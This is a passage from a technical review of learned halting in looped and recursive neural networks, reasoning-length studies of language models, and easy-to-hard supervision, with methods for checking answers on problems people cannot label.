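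*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) reports the opposite problem in small looped language models, which were trained with four loops and had their predictions checked after each one. In some of these models the internal state grew very large, reaching an average length of about 39,000 in one case. The output layer rescales the state before reading it, so it responds only to the state's direction. A perpendicular change of length 10 turns a state of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but a state of length 39,000 by less than 0.02 degrees, so later loops have almost no effect on the prediction once the state is that large.

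A halting rule looks excellent on a model that never learned to use its extra loops. On one such model, with 44 million parameters, a rule allowed to raise perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by up to 1% stopped after the first loop on every sequence. That model had a perplexity of 6.04 with all four loops, while a similar model whose state stayed small reached 5.38 and improved with more loops. A flat, low step count in a language model could also mean that the model never learned to use more steps, in which case a better halting head wouldn't help.

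### Puzzle solvers that halt in training

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million parameters and alternates between two small networks that update at different rates. A fixed series of these updates counts here as one step, because the halting head acts only at the end of the series. The head estimates two values, one for halting now and one for continuing, and the network halts when the first is larger. At step $m$, below the cap, their training targets are

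$$G^m_{\text{halt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad G^m_{\text{continue}} = \max\left(Q^{m+1}_{\text{halt}},\, Q^{m+1}_{\text{continue}}\right)$$

where the $Q$ values are the head's own estimates one step later. Suppose the head gives halting a value of 0.3 now, and would give 0.5 to halting and 0.7 to continuing after the next step. The target for continuing is 0.7, so the network should carry on. These targets include no charge for time. Once an answer is right and stays right, both are close to 1, and small errors in the estimates decide when the network stops.

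HRM solved more Sudoku puzzles when the cap on steps was higher at test time than in training. A network trained with a cap of 8 steps kept improving as the test cap was raised to 16. The gain was minimal on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The paper attributes this to the puzzles' solutions, which need only a few transformations.

The halting head probably didn't cause those extra steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that HRM halts early only in training and runs all its steps at test time. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the original code the same way and modifies it so the head also works during evaluation.

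In training, halting lets the network train on more puzzles in the same time, because a new puzzle replaces each one that the head marks as finished. HRM averaged fewer than two steps per Sudoku puzzle. Since puzzles marked as solved leave early, the later steps train mainly on those that remain unsolved. This could help long runs on hard puzzles, provided that enough puzzles reach the later steps during training.

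Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose wrong stops on Sudoku were described earlier. TRM uses one two-layer network and a head that outputs only the probability that the current answer is completely right. Training on a puzzle ends when this probability exceeds one half. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Restoring HRM's two-output head lowered TRM's score to 86.1% and doubled the number of passes through the network in training.

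Papers differ in whether they use TRM's head at test time. *Resample the Answer* (2026) describes the standard evaluation, which runs every step without using the head. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), the network stops as soon as the head predicts that the answer is correct, up to a limit of 16 steps. Reported accuracy for TRM may therefore include stopping errors, depending on the paper.

### More steps on the same puzzles

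TRM can run for many more steps than it did in training. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, retrained it and measured 83.6% on Sudoku with the usual 16 steps and 92.1% with 320. The extra steps corrected about half the errors. This fits the earlier finding that most of TRM's failures were runs that reached the step limit without a solution.

The other half are harder to fix by running more steps. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) notes that TRM sometimes gets stuck on a wrong solution. Where it gets stuck seems to depend on its starting state, because a majority vote over 20 runs from random starting states raised accuracy to 91.2%. In Anil and colleagues' terms, TRM is not path independent on these puzzles.

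Baek and colleagues built GRAM, a model that adds a learned random change to its state as it computes. A majority vote over twenty runs of 16 steps each solved 96.1% of the puzzles. The runs needed about as much computation as TRM's 320 steps, but because they ran in parallel, they took 0.18 seconds per puzzle, compared with 2.8 for TRM. GRAM has an optional halting head like TRM's, which the researchers switched off for these comparisons.

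In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM's error falls smoothly with more steps when averaged over many puzzles, but tends to drop suddenly on individual puzzles. A halting head that stops the model when progress stalls could stop it just before the drop.

None of these Sudoku results involves puzzles harder than the training set. The main tests of larger step limits compare as follows.

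| Test | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Test inputs | What set the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 4, after an early stage with 8 | up to 8 | ordinary benchmarks | the researchers |
| Huginn | random, about 32 on average | up to 64 | ordinary benchmarks | the researchers |
| HRM, Sudoku | up to 8 | up to 16 | same mix as in training | probably the researchers |
| TRM, Sudoku | up to 16 | up to 320 | same mix as in training | the researchers |
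| GRAM, images of digits | up to 16 | up to 256 | no input | the researchers |

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) tested HRM, TRM and similar networks on inputs outside the training range, using arithmetic and the Game of Life, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. On the Game of Life, the study's own model and another called URM did about as well outside the range as within it, while TRM did little better than a network without repetition. But the main evaluation disabled learned halting and ran every example for the full number of steps, so these experiments do not show whether a halting head on a puzzle solver would give harder puzzles the extra steps they need.

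### Ending a written chain of thought

A language model that reasons in writing also learns when to stop. At each token it can end the reasoning and give its answer, much as older text generators learned when to produce an end token. The number of loops no longer limits the computation, though the maximum output length still does.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they were well below their output limits. They therefore used less computation on harder puzzles, whereas the small networks in earlier experiments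 mostly took more steps on harder inputs or stayed at the same number.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that lists the model Claude Opus as an author, Alex Lawsen objected to how the study scored the answers. The models had to write out every move. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens each is far more than the 64,000 tokens available. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models could write one. Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three had no solution.

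Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but neither accounts for all the failures. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs only 1,023 moves, which would fit easily in a model's output. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the tests with changes that addressed the criticism. Even when the models were allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, they had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large are solvable only with a bigger boat, which allows the same short pattern to repeat, so the number of travelers is a poor measure of difficulty.

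The drop in reasoning length doesn't show that the models halted too early. *The Illusion of Thinking* didn't make them continue after they stopped, so it is unknown whether more reasoning would have corrected any answers. The models it tested are also well over a year old, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't indicate what current models can solve.

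## Training on easy problems and trusting the answers to hard ones

People can label easy problems quickly and reliably, but they may be unable to check the answers to the hardest ones. Easy-to-hard supervision means training a system on the easy problems and then using it on the hard ones. Learned halting seems well suited to this because a network might make up for the missing labels by running longer. But it would have to stop at the right time on problems where nobody can tell whether it did.

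### Easy-to-hard supervision in language models

Much of the recent work on this question in language models builds on two papers from 2024. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them labeled easy questions, labeled hard questions or no labels at all. They measured how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy ones provided:

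$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is accuracy on hard questions. If accuracy is 50% without labels, 60% with hard labels and 58% with easy labels, then easy labels recover 80% of the gain from hard labels, although the model still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

The main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. The model either had eight or ten examples in its prompt or was trained on 160. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit. They could work better than hard ones when the hard labels were less reliable, such as when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Easy examples recovered less of the benefit when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples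 recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a second model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, then had it score solutions at levels 4 and 5. They used the scores to choose among many sampled solutions or as a reward for further training. With further training, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when the scores were used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem.

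We can infer little about hard problems from the 34.0% score. The same model scored 28.8% before the reward training, and the reported percentages imply that its correct answers rose from 105 to 128 on the 238 easier problems but only from 39 to 42 on the 262 harder ones. Choosing among samples helped more in a programming test, where a judge trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

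Later results are less encouraging about large gaps in difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. In their statistical model, a language model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

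One study sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the gap between training and test levels grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. Some levels held fewer than 100 questions, which may explain part of the loss.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty were a poor match for how hard questions were for models. A set of questions that people consider hard may therefore contain many that are easy for models, which could help explain the more optimistic results of 2024.

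Two papers from 2026 suggest that the training method and the mix of problems matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, training only on small planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method tested except ordinary fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* studies models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Models trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a broad mixture.

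These results don't carry over directly to small networks with halting heads. Hase and colleagues suspect that a few easy examples bring out knowledge that a language model already has from pretraining, and Llama 2's pretraining data probably included plenty of college-level science. A looped network trained from scratch on 20-digit sums has had no training on longer ones, so it has to extend the method it learned.

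### The argument for learned halting

The case for relying on a halting network on hard problems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on easy labels produces a step that the network can reuse.
2. The stopping rule responds to whether the work is done.
3. The step and the stopping rule both keep working on harder inputs.
4. Extra computation can therefore replace the missing labels.

There is good evidence that networks sometimes learn a reusable step. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines looped transformers that follow a chain of relations through a set of linked facts. The networks trained on inputs of up to length 12, and their learned attention pattern continued at later positions. When the researchers replaced the state that the network uses at the fourteenth link of a length-20 input, the network followed that link correctly only 9.4% of the time, so it was still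 relying on this state beyond the training length. The computation frontier in the decimal addition network also fits a reusable step.

Training doesn't reliably produce a reusable step. Moosa and colleagues found networks that had apparently learned a separate solution for each input size. A network can also learn a reusable step that doesn't work on every input. For example, dead-end filling works on mazes of any size but fails on mazes with loops.

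The evidence that stopping rules respond to the work being finished is weaker. The best example trained only on final answers is the addition network of Ibrahimli and colleagues, which became more likely to halt just after each digit became readable. The box-swapping network of Wang and colleagues stopped accurately on much longer problems, but its training included labels for when the work was finished.

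Step counts that rise with difficulty are poor evidence for this premise, because they rose even in the network by Moosa and colleagues that sets its number of steps in advance. The stopping rule also depends on settings that the labels don't determine, such as the time penalty in ACT.

The addition results support the third premise on harder inputs, but only up to 1.8 times the training length at best. The results on mathematics questions with added clauses are evidence against it. Even the head that could monitor the computation took no more steps on the harder versions, and always running eight steps barely helped, so neither the stopping rule nor the repeated computation had adapted to the harder questions.

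The conclusion therefore holds for some tasks over some range, and we can't tell from easy labels where that range ends. Samiei and colleagues argue that more training data can't fix this, because someone can always construct a problem whose solution is more complex than any in the training set. They conclude that the network's design has to favor solutions that extend to harder problems. Repeating a block does this to some extent, but the computation it repeats still depends on training.

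### What easy labels cannot show

Suppose two stopping rules, $a$ and $b$, control the same repeated block and stop at steps $N_a(x)$ and $N_b(x)$ on input $x$. If they stop at the same step on every easy input in the training set $E$, then

$$\sum_{x \in E} L\left(y_x, \hat{y}_{N_a(x)}\right) = \sum_{x \in E} L\left(y_x, \hat{y}_{N_b(x)}\right)$$

where $y_x$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the error. This is true for any labels, so more accurate labeling of the same inputs wouldn't help. The rules don't even have to stop at the same step, as long as both stop on right answers. In the made-up addition example, the clock, the size rule and the readiness rule all had perfect training accuracy. Which one a network learns then depends on the time penalty, the prior, the network's design and chance.

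A premature halt is also hard to notice afterwards, because the output layer can produce a complete answer at any step. The clock that stops with 20 of 40 digits finished still prints a full-length number, and a parity network prints "odd" or "even" whether or not it has accounted for every bit. When a network reaches the step cap instead, as TRM did in most of its Sudoku failures, the user at least has a reason to doubt the answer.

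Training many networks and keeping the one that does best on easy problems doesn't solve this. Suppose ten networks all add 20-digit numbers perfectly, but on 40-digit numbers two of them score 90% and the other eight score 10%. The developer can't tell them apart by testing on 20-digit numbers, however large the test, so the chance of picking a good one is one in five and the expected accuracy on 40-digit numbers is 26%.

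Kuo and colleagues observed this kind of variation in networks that had similar accuracy on short additions. Controlling one source of chance did not remove it. With the length-matched schedule, the standard deviation between runs, averaged over the longer test lengths, was about 12 percentage points when both the initial weights and the order of the training data varied, and about 16 points when only one of them did.

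### Step counts are labels too

Fan and colleagues supplied the number of steps, which avoids the need to learn a stopping rule, but the count is itself a form of supervision. They also note that their approach doesn't cover tasks that need several different loops in a row.

Many real tasks don't come with such a count. Nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take to find a fault in a program or prove an open conjecture, and two programs of the same length can need very different amounts of work. The number of steps in a person's solution may not be a good substitute. Kordi and colleagues compared it with how hard each problem was for language models, and found a correlation of 0.49 on grade-school word problems but −0.08 on competition mathematics. This suggests that human step counts can be a poor guide to what is difficult for models, although it doesn't measure how many loops a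 network needs.

### Checking answers without many hard labels

One check that takes little compute is to run the network past its halt step and see whether the answer changes. It should work well on the made-up addition network with the clock, which stops at step 20 but would finish four more digits if run for another five steps. If those digits were random guesses at step 20, the answer would stay the same in only about one in 10,000 sums. A change shows that something is wrong but not which answer is right.

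How informative a change is depends on how the network was trained. Kuo and colleagues measured how often the answer changes from one step to the next:

$$\Pr_x\left[\hat{y}_{K+1}(x) \ne \hat{y}_K(x)\right]$$

This rate fell faster in networks trained with randomized step counts than in those trained with fixed or length-matched step counts. The answers of the latter networks could keep changing over many steps. Fan and colleagues' networks kept their answers for a while on most tasks, but not on parity or on counting the ones in a string, so the check would raise false alarms on those two tasks.

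Checking whether the answer changes after a few more steps misses wrong answers that are stable, such as DT-Net's on mazes with loops. It can also miss that a network has stopped too early, because a few more steps would show no change if the network is partway through a long computation that hasn't yet affected its output.

Another option is to train several networks independently and trust the answers they agree on. This works best for long answers, where independent mistakes would rarely be identical. It is less useful for yes-or-no questions. If two networks are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 52% of questions, and 69% of those shared answers are right.

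However, networks trained on the same easy problems may not make independent mistakes. A separately trained maze solver with the same design as DT-Net also learned to fill dead ends, so the two would probably agree on many wrong answers in mazes with loops. Kuo and colleagues' reward-trained networks had similar accuracy across runs on the copying task, but this doesn't show that they agreed, because they could have been failing on different inputs. Training each extra network in this research took less than four hours on one graphics processor, but training extra large language models would be very expensive.

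A small set of labeled hard problems gives more direct evidence. If a network gets 100 randomly chosen hard problems right, its error rate on problems of that kind is probably below 3%, because a network with a higher rate would get all 100 right less than 5% of the time. Even 20 problems would usually be enough to tell a network that scores 90% from one that scores 10%. If the developer uses the set to choose among many networks, they need a second set to measure the chosen network's accuracy fairly.

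But these problems have to resemble the ones that matter, and people can only label problems they can solve. Ibrahimli and colleagues' 20-digit addition network would do very well on a labeled set of sums with 21 to 30 digits, yet its accuracy drops beyond 34. If people choose the set by what seems difficult to them, it may also leave out problems that are hard for the network. Labels can be wrong too, and a perfect system would score only 60% if 40% of them were, which is the highest error rate Hase and colleagues cite on some specialized questions for physicists who have a PhD or are studying for one.

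Some answers are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. A short program can check whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules and matches the given digits, or whether a route through a maze is unbroken. If the answer fails the check, the network can continue from where it stopped, so halting too early only adds some extra checking, provided the network eventually finds the right answer. Developers could also train on hard problems directly, because an exact check can largely replace labels.

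The check has to cover every requirement on the answer. In a maze with loops, a program can quickly confirm that a route reaches the goal, but that doesn't show that the route is the shortest. To check a parity answer, a program would have to read every bit again, which amounts to solving the problem.

When no exact check exists, developers can train a model to judge answers, as Sun and colleagues did. But a judge trained on easy problems may also fail on hard ones. In one of their experiments, a model's accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7% after it was trained with the judge's scores on problems of all levels.
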